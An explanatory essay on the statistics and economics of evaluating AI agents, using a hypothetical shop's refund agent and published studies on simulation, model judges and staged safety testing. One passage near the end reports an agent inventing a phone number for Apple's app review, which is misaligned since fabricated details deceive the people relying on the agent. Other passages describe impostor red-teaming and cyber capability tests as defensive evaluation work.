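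AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for how well the models can work through this network, because better software or a larger budget might help them do better. But the result doesn't establish a minimum for attacks on real companies, because the models had a head start and no security team was trying to stop them.

### A hundred short runs or ten long ones

Suppose the shop has 100 million tokens to spend on each of its two models. At about $2.30 per million tokens, the price implied by GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, that costs about $230 per model. That budget covers either 100 runs of 1 million tokens or 10 runs of 10 million, with a new fraud case for each run.

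| Question | 100 short runs | 10 long runs |
|---|---|---|
| How often does Marathon succeed within 1 million tokens? | 35%, ±9 points | 35%, ±30 points |
| How often does it succeed within 10 million? | No answer | 70%, ±28 points |
| Which model is better at 1 million? | Right 98% of the time | Often wrong or tied |
| Which model is better at 10 million? | No answer | Right 68% of the time, tied 14% |
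| How common could a failure be if the test finds none? | Up to 3% of short runs | Up to 26% of long runs |

The short runs are much more precise, but they are misleading for choosing a model for long investigations. They would favour Sprint 98% of the time, leading the shop to buy the worse model with confidence. Ten long runs would at least leave the shop unsure which model is better. The shop would need about 160 long runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting Marathon's 15-point lead at 10 million tokens.

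When testing whether a model can do something at all, the choice between a few long runs and many short ones depends on how much a larger budget per run raises the chance of success. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of long runs. Ten long runs have an 89% chance of including at least one success. If the model succeeds in 1% of short runs, 100 of them have a 63% chance, and if it succeeds in 3%, they have a 95% chance. The two designs are equally likely to produce a success when the short-run success rate is about 2%. If the task is impossible within 1 million tokens, no number of short runs will show that the model can do it.

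The 10 million tokens also allow less than ten times as much work as 1 million, because the agent rereads its conversation at every turn. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 500 new tokens a turn, as in the earlier example, 1 million tokens last for about 60 turns and 10 million for just under 200.

In the shop's favour, most long runs won't use their full allowance. If a run stops as soon as it succeeds, its average length is the area above the success curve. For a limit L and a share S(t) of runs that have succeeded by t tokens,

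average tokens per run = ∫₀ᴸ (1 − S(t)) dt

Linear interpolation between the points in Marathon's row gives about 4.5 million tokens per run for a limit of 10 million. The 100 million tokens would then cover about 22 long runs instead of 10. Stopping runs at the first success requires a judge that can recognise success during the run, which is easier for a practice network than for a fraud report.

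### When to give up on a run

Stopping every run at 3 million tokens would save more than half the tokens for either model, but it would lower Sprint's score by 1 point and Marathon's by 14. Both models have a similar share of runs unfinished at that point, 46% for Sprint and 44% for Marathon. However, only about 2% of Sprint's unfinished runs will succeed by 10 million tokens, compared with 32% of Marathon's.

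EarlyEval could make the same mistake with Marathon if all its training runs came from models like Sprint.

The shop could let a random one in seven of the unfinished runs continue to 10 million, and assume that the others would have succeeded at the same rate. This removes the bias. For Sprint, it gives the same precision as running everything to the end, with about half the tokens. For Marathon, the same precision takes almost twice as many tokens, because a large and uncertain number of late successes has to be estimated from a few runs.

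Before setting a stopping rule for a new model, the shop should let some runs go to the full limit. Twenty full-length runs have a 95% chance of including at least one that succeeds after 3 million tokens if the model is like Marathon, and an 18% chance if it is like Sprint.

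## Combining cheap and expensive tests

If the shop lets a random share of unfinished runs continue, it can use those few long runs to correct the many short ones. The same idea works for simulated customers. The shop can run most of its refund scenarios in simulation, give some of the same scenarios to people, and use the difference between the two sets of results to correct the simulated average. On average, the corrected result matches a test with people, however unrealistic the simulated customers are. It isn't always more precise than spending the whole budget on people, and for the refund agent the gain in precision is small.

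### Correcting the cheap average

The correction takes four steps:

1. Run the agent on N scenarios with simulated customers.
2. Pick n of those scenarios at random and run them again with people.
3. On those n scenarios, subtract the simulated success rate from the rate with people.
4. Add that gap to the simulated success rate on all N scenarios.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs, and the shop repeats 100 of the scenarios with people.

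| | Succeeds with a person | Fails with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in simulation | 59 | 12 |
| Fails in simulation | 7 | 22 |

On these 100 scenarios, the agent succeeded 71% of the time in simulation and 66% with people. The gap is −5 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 5 = 65%.

If fᵢ is the simulated result on scenario i and Yᵢ is the result with a person (1 for success, 0 for failure), then

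estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum covers all N scenarios and the second covers only the n pairs. If simulated customers are too lenient, the first term is too high on average and the second is too low by the same amount, so the bias cancels.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature on using it to evaluate AI systems.

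### How much to trust the simulation

The full correction adds random error of its own, because each simulated run involves luck too. A weight, β, limits this:

estimate = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ + β × (simulated rate on all N − simulated rate on the n pairs)

This is the same estimate as before when β = 1, and it ignores the simulation when β = 0. In the example, the 100 paired scenarios were slightly easier than average, since the simulated rate was 71% on them and 70% overall. The 66% with people should therefore come down by a small amount that depends on β.

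The best β is the covariance of the two results divided by the variance of the simulated result. Here that is 0.121 / 0.206 = 0.59, which gives an estimate of 65.4%. Any β chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, so a poor choice only makes the estimate less precise. This weighted version is traditionally called the method of control variates and is much older than prediction-powered inference.

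The 1,000 simulated runs and 100 human-played ones cost $1,800. The next table compares ways to spend that money.

| Design | Human-played runs | Simulated runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 0 | 3,000 | 5.1 points |
| People only | 150 | 0 | 3.9 points |
| Full correction (β = 1) | 100 | 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| Best weight (β = 0.59) | 100 | 1,000 | 4.0 points |
| Best weight and best mix | 130 | 400 | 3.7 points |

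The shop spent too much on simulation. Even with the best weight, its 1,000 simulated runs were worth slightly less than the 50 extra human-played runs it could have bought instead. A better mix of simulated and human-played runs does only slightly better than human-played runs alone.

### What the best mix can save

Engineers have studied this problem for years, because they often have both a slow, accurate simulation and a fast, rough one. *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2016) gives the best mix for any number of cheap models. The case with one cheap test is short enough to derive here.

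Let ρ be the correlation between the cheap and expensive results on the same scenario, and σ² the variance of a single expensive result. With the best β,

variance of the estimate = σ² × ( (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N )

Simulation can predict a share ρ² of the variance. All N scenarios help reduce that part, but only the n human-played runs reduce the rest.

Let C be the price of an expensive run and c the price of a cheap one, so the budget is nC + Nc. Multiplying the bracket by the budget gives

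(1 − ρ²)C + ρ²c + (1 − ρ²)c × N/n + ρ²C × n/N

Only the last two terms depend on the mix. As in the earlier calculation for repeats, their sum is smallest where they are equal. If w = c/C is the price ratio, that happens at

N/n = ρ / √( (1 − ρ²) × w )

The whole expression then equals (√((1 − ρ²)C) + ρ√c)². For expensive runs alone it would be C. Dividing one by the other gives the variance of the best mix as a fraction of the variance of expensive tests alone, at the same budget:

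(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√w)²

A simulated refund run costs $0.60 and a human-played one costs $12, so the cost ratio w is 0.05. The table shows what $2,400 buys, using the example's usual variance of 0.21.

| Correlation | Human-played runs | Simulated runs | Standard error | Variance saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 200 | 0 | 3.2 points | – |
| 0.6 | 171 | 580 | 3.0 points | 13% |
| 0.8 | 154 | 920 | 2.5 points | 39% |
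| 0.9 | 137 | 1,260 | 2.1 points | 59% |
| 0.95 | 119 | 1,620 | 1.7 points | 72% |

The shop could instead spend less. At a correlation of 0.9, about 56 human-played runs and 510 simulated ones would cost $974 and match the precision of 200 human-played runs. That would also shorten the wait if people are hard to book.

Mixing cheap and expensive tests is worthwhile only if the correlation between their results is above 2√w / (1 + w), where w is the cheap test's cost divided by the expensive test's. This threshold is about 0.43 for the shop. It falls to 0.20 if the cheap test costs a hundredth as much as the expensive one, and rises to 0.80 if it costs a quarter as much.

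Very fast, very accurate models can save far more. In one of Peherstorfer and colleagues' examples, a full simulation of a chemical reactor took 44 seconds and a simplified one took 0.0002 seconds, and their outputs had a correlation of 0.996. By the formula, combining the two cuts the variance about 115-fold.

### Luck limits the correlation

The refund agent can't come close to that, because chance would make some pairs of runs turn out differently even if every scenario were exactly as hard with a simulated customer as with a person. The two results share only the variance between scenarios, which is 0.12 of a total of 0.21, so their correlation can be at most 0.57. At that correlation, the best mix saves 10%.

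*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for systems that learn by trial and error. Simulated outcomes are drawn independently of real ones, so simulation can't reduce the randomness of the real outcomes.

Averaging several simulated runs of each scenario raises the correlation but costs more. With two runs per scenario, the highest possible correlation is 0.64, and the saving drops to 6% because each simulated result costs twice as much. Even free, unlimited simulation could save at most 57%, the share of the variance that lies between scenarios.

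These figures also assume that the shop already has plenty of scenarios, perhaps from its records of past requests. If staff had to write each one for $20, mixing would be worthwhile only at a correlation above 0.87, which this agent can't reach.

A tester can estimate the correlation from a pilot or from earlier runs. Peherstorfer and colleagues note that a small pilot is usually enough to choose the mix of tests, because small errors in the estimated correlation barely change the best mix. Deciding whether to combine the tests at all can take more data. If the correlation across 20 pairs of results is 0.56, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so the simulator could be useless or excellent. With 100 pairs, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.7.

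### Results from cars and robots

Correlations can be much higher for self-driving cars. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combined real drives with simulations that reconstruct recorded scenes. For 138 real events at intersections, they compared how close the car came to another vehicle with the distance in a simulation of the same scene, and found a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 simulated scenes cut the variance of the estimated average distance by 83%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 events for the same precision. Replaying the same scene removes much of the random variation, and a distance contains more information than a pass or a fail.

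The same method can combine two simulators. In another of their tests, the cheap simulator moved the surrounding traffic along fixed paths, while the expensive one let it react to the car. The two simulators' results had a correlation of 0.79 on one measure of driving, and combining them gave the same precision with 350 expensive runs as 715 expensive runs alone. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the expensive result from the cheap results and features of the scene. This raised the correlation to 0.83 and lowered the number of expensive runs needed to 303.

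For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance by 0.3%. Training a predictor on 50 of the 200 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate. Luo and colleagues write that matching the improved result would take 38% more real tests, but this leaves out the pairs used for training. The variances they report imply only about 6% more when those pairs are counted.

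In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method, SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up objects. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each one from a photograph. Each estimate used 60 pairs of real and simulated results, plus hundreds of simulated results with other objects. To reduce the effect of chance, they gave the robot's software the same random seed in real and simulated runs, and for each real run they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions.

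They tested a program trained on a single task, called a diffusion policy, and a general-purpose robot model, π0.

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

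The third test left out the hardest starting position. Without it, the robot scored 98% on average in real trials, which left little variation for the simulation to predict. SureSim applies the full correction (β = 1), which in this case would have doubled the variance. The comparison also suggests that much of the 0.59 correlation came from the simulation identifying one hard position, not from predicting which objects the robot would struggle with.

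The savings include only real trials, not the work of making 3D models, matching the cameras and adjusting the simulated lighting. A laboratory that tests many robot programs with the same equipment can spread that work across them, but for a single test it could easily outweigh the benefit of saving 20 or so trials.

### Model judges and human reviewers

Correction is more promising when the cheap and expensive tests score the same run. If a model judge and a human reviewer read the same conversation, the luck in that conversation affects both scores, so the 0.57 limit no longer applies.

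In the earlier example of judging whether the agent explains its decisions clearly, suppose the shop has thousands of stored conversations. Each conversation costs $0.06 to check with the judge and $3.33 with a reviewer. If 70% of the explanations are clear and the reviewers are always right, the savings are as follows.

| Judge's error rate | Correlation with reviewers | Variance saved |
|---|---|---|
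| 20% | 0.57 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.77 | 46% |
| 5% | 0.88 | 66% |

If the shop also had to pay for new conversations, the saving would fall to 20% with the 10% judge and to less than 3% with the 20% judge.

Real judges may be much worse on subjective questions. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 which of two chatbot answers was better, and GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time. If people chose each side equally often and there were no ties, this would mean a correlation of about 0.37. Even if the judge cost nothing, it could then reduce the variance by only 13%. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict from the text when the judge and people would agree.

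*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that correcting a judge's scores for its error rates, as in the earlier example, can also give a more precise estimate than human scoring alone, especially if the judge is accurate and the true success rate is near 50%.

All these corrections need some human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's ordinary comparisons contain no information about how much of its preference reflects quality rather than bias. For example, if a judge prefers longer answers, another million comparisons would not help determine whether longer answers are better.

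### Finding failures instead of estimating a rate

*Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) distinguishes fusion, which combines cheap and expensive results, from filtering, which uses the expensive model only when a cheap one indicates that it is needed. Prediction-powered inference is a kind of fusion. Filtering suits a search for failures, which doesn't require an accurate average.

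In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to look for crashes and near misses in self-driving software. They first ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator and trained classifiers to predict whether the two would agree on a pass or a fail. An evolutionary search then created new scenarios by recombining and altering the most dangerous ones so far. Each new scenario ran in the simple simulator if the classifier predicted agreement with high confidence, and in the detailed one otherwise. The researchers counted a failure only if it also occurred in the detailed simulator.

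In the same search time, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Those figures exclude the training runs. Including the 592 detailed ones would shrink the 31% reduction to 18%, before counting the runs that confirmed failures.

Training also took time, including 7.4 hours for one of the driving systems. In emergency-braking tests, the detailed simulator alone found a failure every 142 seconds. SimFusion took 44 seconds per failure, or 62 with the training time spread over the study's six searches. If a team ran only one search, SimFusion would take about 152 seconds per failure, slightly longer than the detailed simulator alone. With two searches it would take 98 seconds, so training saves time overall once the team reuses the classifier.

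The classifier also accounts for less of SimFusion's gains than Sorokin and colleagues suggest. They attribute the gains to the classifier, not to combining the simulators. Compared with a version that chose between the simulators at random, SimFusion found 17% more failures for one driving system and 22% more for the other. This implies that random choice would have provided about 70% of the gain over the detailed simulator.

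SimFusion's search deliberately creates dangerous scenarios, so its results can't serve as a failure rate. In the emergency-braking tests, 60% of its scenarios failed, compared with 20% in the search that used only the detailed simulator, although both tested the same software. SimFusion also misses failures. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 16% to 20% failed in the detailed one.

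The two simulators would also work poorly together for estimating a rate. They agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but almost entirely on passes. The paper's precision and recall figures imply correlations of about 0.05 and −0.14. The simple simulator was also only 1.8 to 4 times as fast, so mixing the two would help only if their correlation were at least 0.80.

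The shop can use the same approach without a classifier. It can search for failures with simulated customers, then have people replay the failed scenarios to see which failures are real. To estimate a failure rate, it would also need a separate random sample of ordinary requests.

### What breaks the correction

The pairs have to represent the scenarios the shop cares about. Suppose simulation overstates the success rate by 2 points on simple requests, which make up 70% of requests, and by 12 points on complicated ones. The average gap is 5 points. If the shop gives only simple requests to people, perhaps because they take less time, it will subtract 2 points instead of 5 and report 68% when the true rate is 65%.

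SureSim may have this problem, because its extra simulated objects came from an online collection rather than from the set of real objects. In the test with four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 82.0% on the paired objects but 77.2% on the extra ones. The full correction therefore gives about 78%, although the average in the real trials was 82.5%. Chance may explain some of the difference, but the extra objects may also have been harder. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

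The choice of people in the pairs matters as well as the choice of scenarios, because *Lost in Simulation* found that the bias differed between groups of customers. Comparing transcripts can't replace the pairs, because conversations with simulated and real customers in that study had similar numbers of turns and words per turn even though the agent's success rates differed.

Most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier results don't affect which scenarios the tester picks next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. A team that sends people extra scenarios wherever the gap looks large breaks this assumption, so it needs a method that doesn't rely on it.

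The shop needs new pairs for each new version of the agent. If the shop measured the gap on the earlier agent that looked up orders and applied that gap to the one that asked six questions, it would subtract 4 points instead of 12 and report 70% when the true rate is 62%. The shop can still use old pairs to choose β and the mix, because outdated choices make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

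*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that using a judge to compare two models is riskier than using it to score one, because a correction may not work equally well for both.

Simulated customers trained on old conversations can be especially unreliable with a new agent. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulator becomes biased if someone labeled its training conversations after seeing how they ended. Suppose a conversation is labeled "customer gave up". The customer may have given up because the old agent was slow, but the simulator learns to give up whenever it gets that label, even if the new agent is fast.

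Badithela and colleagues found that the intervals from Luo and colleagues' method can become less reliable as the number of simulated runs grows, because a small set of pairs may give too low an estimate of the variance. One hundred pairs are also far too few to show whether simulation accurately estimates the rate of a rare failure, such as a refund paid to an impostor.

Finally, the correction can only make the estimate match the expensive test. The testers who play customers are paid to finish the conversation, so they may be more patient than someone who wants a refund during a lunch break. If the agent succeeds with 65% of paid testers and 60% of real customers, the corrected estimate will approach 65%. The shop can check for this after release by having staff review a random sample of real refund conversations and comparing the success rate with the predicted rate.

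## Choosing a design for a decision

An accurate estimate can be worth less than it costs. If the shop would release its refund agent whether the success rate was 60% or 65%, it gains nothing by paying to find out which it is. Decision theory offers a way to estimate how much a test is worth before running it.

### What a test is worth

A test is worth the expected improvement in the decision it informs. If U(a) is the payoff from choosing option a, and x is the test result, then

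value of the test = E_x[ max_a E(U(a) | x) ] − max_a E(U(a))

The last term is the expected payoff of the best choice without the test. The term before it is the expected payoff if the shop makes the best choice after seeing the result, averaged over all possible results. The test is worth running if its value exceeds its cost plus the cost of waiting for it.

Suppose the shop has a new version of its agent that approves refunds without asking staff. Releasing it would gain the shop $20,000 over a year if it is reliable and lose $30,000 if it isn't. Keeping the current version changes nothing. The shop thinks the new version has a 70% chance of being reliable, so without a test, the shop should release it, for an expected payoff of 0.7 × $20,000 − 0.3 × $30,000 = $5,000.

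Testing both versions on 100 scenarios costs $120. Suppose the result is correct 80% of the time, whether or not the new version is reliable.

| Test result | Chance | Expected payoff of releasing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 62% | $15,160 | Release |
| Bad | 38% | −$11,580 | Keep the current version |

With the test, the expected payoff is 0.62 × $15,160, or about $9,400, so the test is worth $4,400. If waiting a day costs the shop $100, the net gain is $4,180. Even a perfect test would be worth only $9,000.

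Even a very precise test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. Suppose another version costs half as much to run, and the shop will release it if it succeeds at least 60% of the time. Earlier tests leave no real doubt that the true rate is between 66% and 74%. Running 10,000 new scenarios would cost $6,000 and narrow the estimate to within 0.9 points, but the shop would release the version whatever the result.

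Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply the same reasoning to repairs. They argue that evaluating an agent is a waste of money if engineers can't change it or have fixed their repair schedule in advance. In their study of an AI agent that conducts job interviews, evaluators produced new findings roughly every two weeks between March and August 2026, but engineers updated the live agent only three times. Zhang and Esposito take this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, though a policy of bundling changes into a few releases could produce the same pattern.

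### When one test is worthless but two are not

Suppose the shop is 95% sure the version that approves refunds is reliable. One bad result from the $120 test would lower that to 83%, which is still above the 60% needed to justify a release, so a single test can't change the decision. Two bad results from independent tests would lower it to 54%, and the shop would keep the current version.

The option of running both tests is worth $200 to the shop. Its expected cost is about $148, because the shop needs the second test only if the first goes badly, which happens 23% of the time. If the shop valued each test separately, it would run neither.

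*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) explains why software that recommends tests often makes this mistake. The number of possible test sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests, so developers often valued each test as if the user would decide right after that test.

### Four ways to spend $1,000

Suppose the refund team has $1,000 and one eight-hour working day. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

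- The team has 50 slots for simulated runs. These take 8 minutes on average and 40 at most.
- Four trained testers can work at once. Each human-played run takes a tester 20 minutes, including preparation.
- New scenarios come from records of past requests and cost almost nothing.
- In a long run, the agent handles a simulated week of linked refund cases. This takes four hours and $60 of tokens, plus $40 for someone to spend an hour reading the record. Four people share the reading.
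- The mix uses the best weight and the highest correlation this agent allows, 0.57.

| Design | Cost | Waiting time | Standard error | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,660 simulated runs | $996 | 4.4 to 5.1 hours | 1.1 points | About 5 points too high |
| 83 human-played runs | $996 | 7 hours | 5.0 points | Small, if testers act like customers |
| Mix: 72 human-played, 224 simulated | $998 | 6 hours | 4.8 points | Same as human-played |
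| 10 long runs | $1,000 | 7 hours | 14.5 points | Unknown, and measures success over a week |

The number of testers matters as much as the budget. With only two testers, the 83 human-played runs would take 14 hours, and the team could finish 48 of them in a working day.

The next table shows the smallest effect each design can detect. For the two comparisons, this is the smallest effect that the test has an 80% chance of detecting. A regression test (a check that a change hasn't made the agent worse) can use the whole budget on the new version because the current version's results are already on file. A choice between two new versions requires splitting the budget between them.

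| Design | Drop after a code change | Difference between two versions | Highest failure rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 3.1 points | 4.4 points | 0.18% |
| Human-played | 14 points | 20 points | 3.6% |
| Mix | 15 points | 21 points | 1.3% in simulation, 4.2% with people |
| Long runs | About 40 points | Over 50 points | 26% of simulated weeks |

These figures assume, as before, that the versions' success rates correlate at 0.9 across scenarios. The mix does slightly worse than people alone in the comparisons because most of the variation between two similar versions on the same scenario is luck, which simulation can't predict.

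### Catching a regression

For a code change unrelated to the customer's behaviour, the simulated test is the best choice because its bias should cancel. The shop may not need to spend the whole budget, since detecting a 15-point drop requires only 72 scenarios, which cost $43 and take less than an hour.

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent often have large effects. Given the refund agent's variances, 50 scenarios are enough to reliably detect an 18-point change, and 20 are enough for a 28-point change. Testing a mature agent takes more scenarios because changes to it usually have smaller effects.

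The long runs are more useful for faults that appear late, such as an order number missing from the summary of an old conversation.

### Choosing between two versions

Suppose one version is 4 points better than the other, but the shop doesn't know which. The best test depends on how the versions differ. If they calculate refunds differently, testing with simulated customers inflates both scores by the same amount. If one asks six questions first, as in the earlier example, the worse version scores 4 points higher with simulated customers.

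| Test | Chance of picking the better version: refund calculation | Chance of picking the better version: six questions |
|---|---|---|
| 830 simulated runs of each version | 99% | Less than 1% |
| 41 human-played runs of each version | 71% | 71% |

If the shop doesn't know which situation it is in, simulation is the better choice when the chance of a misleading result like this is below about 28%. Above that, the shop should pay people instead.

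If each point of success is worth $1,000 a year, the right choice gains $4,000 over the wrong one. Compared with tossing a coin, the human-played test is then worth about $860, which is less than the $984 it costs. The simulated test is worth $1,980 for the refund calculation, but with the six questions, a shop that took the result at face value would do worse than by tossing a coin.

Even when simulation works, spending the whole budget is wasteful at these stakes:

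| Scenarios run with both versions | Cost | Chance of picking the better version | Value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $120 | 81% | $1,250 | $1,130 |
| 300 | $360 | 94% | $1,750 | $1,390 |
| 830 | $996 | 99% | $1,980 | $980 |

The last 530 scenarios cost $636 and add about $230 of value. If each point were worth $5,000, they would be worth running.

### Ruling out a harmful refund

None of the four designs can show that the agent makes harmful refunds less than once in 10,000 requests. The best of them, with 1,660 simulated runs and no harmful refunds, can show only that the rate is below about one in 550.

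The shop can do better by making every simulated customer an impostor. If the agent refuses all 1,660, it probably pays fewer than 0.18% of such impostors. If one real customer in 1,000 is an impostor, it would pay an impostor in fewer than about one in 550,000 requests. This limit doesn't cover mistaken payments to genuine customers, and it assumes that real impostors are no better at fooling the agent than the simulated ones.

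Human testers can check that assumption by trying to cheat the agent themselves. If a skilled person would succeed in 4% of attempts, 83 attempts have a 97% chance of revealing the weakness. One success would be enough to stop the release, so the team should run some of these attempts before paying for thousands of simulated ones.

### Testing in stages

Organisations usually combine designs by running cheap tests often and expensive ones rarely. The delivery company DoorDash is a well-documented example, because its customer-support chatbot resembles the refund agent. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, describe the following stages:

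1. After a change, developers run more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes. A model judge checks whether the change fixed the problem.
2. Before deployment, they run the full set of more than 50 evaluations to check that nothing else got worse.
3. An A/B test gives the new version to some real customers and the old version to others.
4. The same evaluations then monitor live conversations.

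Before using the judge, the team compares the judge's verdicts with human labels and revises its instructions until the verdicts and labels agree well enough. Developers previously released each change to about 1% of customers and read the transcripts (Gong and Bamba, 2026, *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots*).

Gong and Bamba checked the simulator on questions about order status. The chatbot escalated 46% of 302 simulated conversations to a person, compared with 44% of 175 real ones. The simulated conversations took five minutes to collect, and the real ones took seven hours. Gong and Bamba conclude that the simulated conversations were representative. But the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the simulator's rate could be 11 points too high. Similar escalation rates also don't show that the chatbot failed for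 the same reasons in both sets.

Anthropic advises running automated tests on every change, reading a sample of transcripts each week, and reserving large human studies for calibrating judges or answering subjective questions. A/B tests take days or weeks.

Quick tests can let small losses add up. Suppose five changes in a row each lower the refund agent's success rate by 1 point. A 50-scenario check would detect each drop only about 5% of the time. The full 1,660-run test would almost certainly detect the total 5-point loss if it compared the new agent with the last release. If it compared the agent only with the previous day's version, it would have about a 15% chance of detecting the latest drop.

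### When a later test can't correct an earlier one

At DoorDash, every change goes through every stage, so a later test can catch what an earlier one missed. But in some safety testing of powerful models, a cheap test helps decide whether to run the expensive one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with automated "Scalable Evaluations" of dangerous capabilities. If a model stays below preset thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can also order "Deep Dives", such as laboratory studies or expert attacks on the model.

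Suppose the cheap tests flag 80% of dangerous models, and deep dives correctly identify 95% of the models they examine.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models caught |
|---|---|
| Deep dive only for flagged models | 76% |
| Same, with a perfect deep dive | 80% |
| Both tests for every model, with independent errors | 99% |

When only the models flagged by cheap tests get an in-depth evaluation, most of the misses come from the cheap tests, and improving the in-depth evaluation barely helps. The cheap tests should therefore flag models readily, even if this causes many false alarms.

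OpenAI has partial remedies, including periodic deep dives to check the automated tests. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This is sensible when OpenAI is uncertain, but it doesn't help when a flawed test makes the company wrongly confident.

Stages also protect less when they share a weakness. DoorDash advises scoring real and simulated sessions with the same rubric and judge, which makes the results comparable and lets engineers reproduce live failures offline. But a judge that can't detect a certain fault in simulated sessions will also miss it in real ones.

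In the job-interview study, a single question about overall quality revealed a problem that a detailed technical checklist missed. On a pre-release channel, reviewers' average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while checklist scores barely changed. The fault never reached the live agent, although Zhang and Esposito found no record of whether the reviews prompted the repair.

Self-driving companies combine many kinds of evidence for the same reason. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release. The evidence comes from simulation, closed tracks and public roads, and the criteria cover subjects from cybersecurity to cars that block traffic. After deployment, Waymo compares its predictions with what happened on the road. The paper argues that no single method can cover every risk.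 It doesn't give the passing scores, so outsiders can't judge how strict the process is.

### How long a result stays useful

A result loses value as the agent and its users change. Let c be the cost of a test, q the variance that builds up each week, and κ the weekly cost of each unit of variance. If each test is precise enough to remove nearly all the accumulated uncertainty, testing every h weeks costs

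c/h + κqh/2

per week. This is lowest at h = √(2c/(κq)), so an agent whose success rate drifts twice as fast (four times the variance) needs testing twice as often. If a test costs $200, the success rate typically drifts by 1 point a week, and each squared point of uncertainty costs $4 a week, the shop should test every ten weeks.

Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a test, the uncertainty about the interview agent was as large as the biggest change they saw from a software update. The plausible range for this estimate was 1 to 21 weeks, and the agent changed mostly in a few sudden jumps. A fixed testing schedule is therefore only a rough guide, and any known change should prompt a new test.

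### Stop sooner or spend more?

Some evaluators think testers waste runs. Pilditch describes a plausible set of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each, repeated five times, which takes a million calls to test one model. A program such as optstop, which stops testing once the result is precise, could free much of that effort for finding rare failures and for testing tasks at the limit of a model's ability.

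Others think cheap tests often measure the wrong thing. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for a few long tests in the real world, where people can step in if an agent meets an irrelevant obstacle. They had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review process, which a test of coding alone would not have revealed.

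That test cost about $1,000. Building the app used only $25 of tokens, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A realistic test can also waste money, and checking less often would presumably have produced the same finding for much less.

Expensive tests are most justified when they are used to find out whether an agent can do something at all. Kapoor and colleagues point out that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. One success shows that a task is possible, though the agent's success rate could be as low as 5%. They accept that such tests can't rank agents reliably or show how often an agent will succeed.

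Expensive tests are also justified when a cheap one leaves out something that affects the decision. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's single-attempt coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Repeating those tests would not have revealed the gains, just as more repeats could not expose the script that D'Oro and colleagues used to replay successful runs without using any input from the screen.

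For the refund team, stopping early is right for detecting large regressions and for choices where a mistake costs little. Paying people to test the agent is right when the versions treat customers differently and enough money depends on the choice, or when the shop needs to know how many real customers the agent will help. Ruling out a rare harmful refund takes a few skilled people who try to cheat the agent, plus many cheap runs. If the team stops its regression test at 72 scenarios, it has $957 left, enough for 1,595 simulated impostors.
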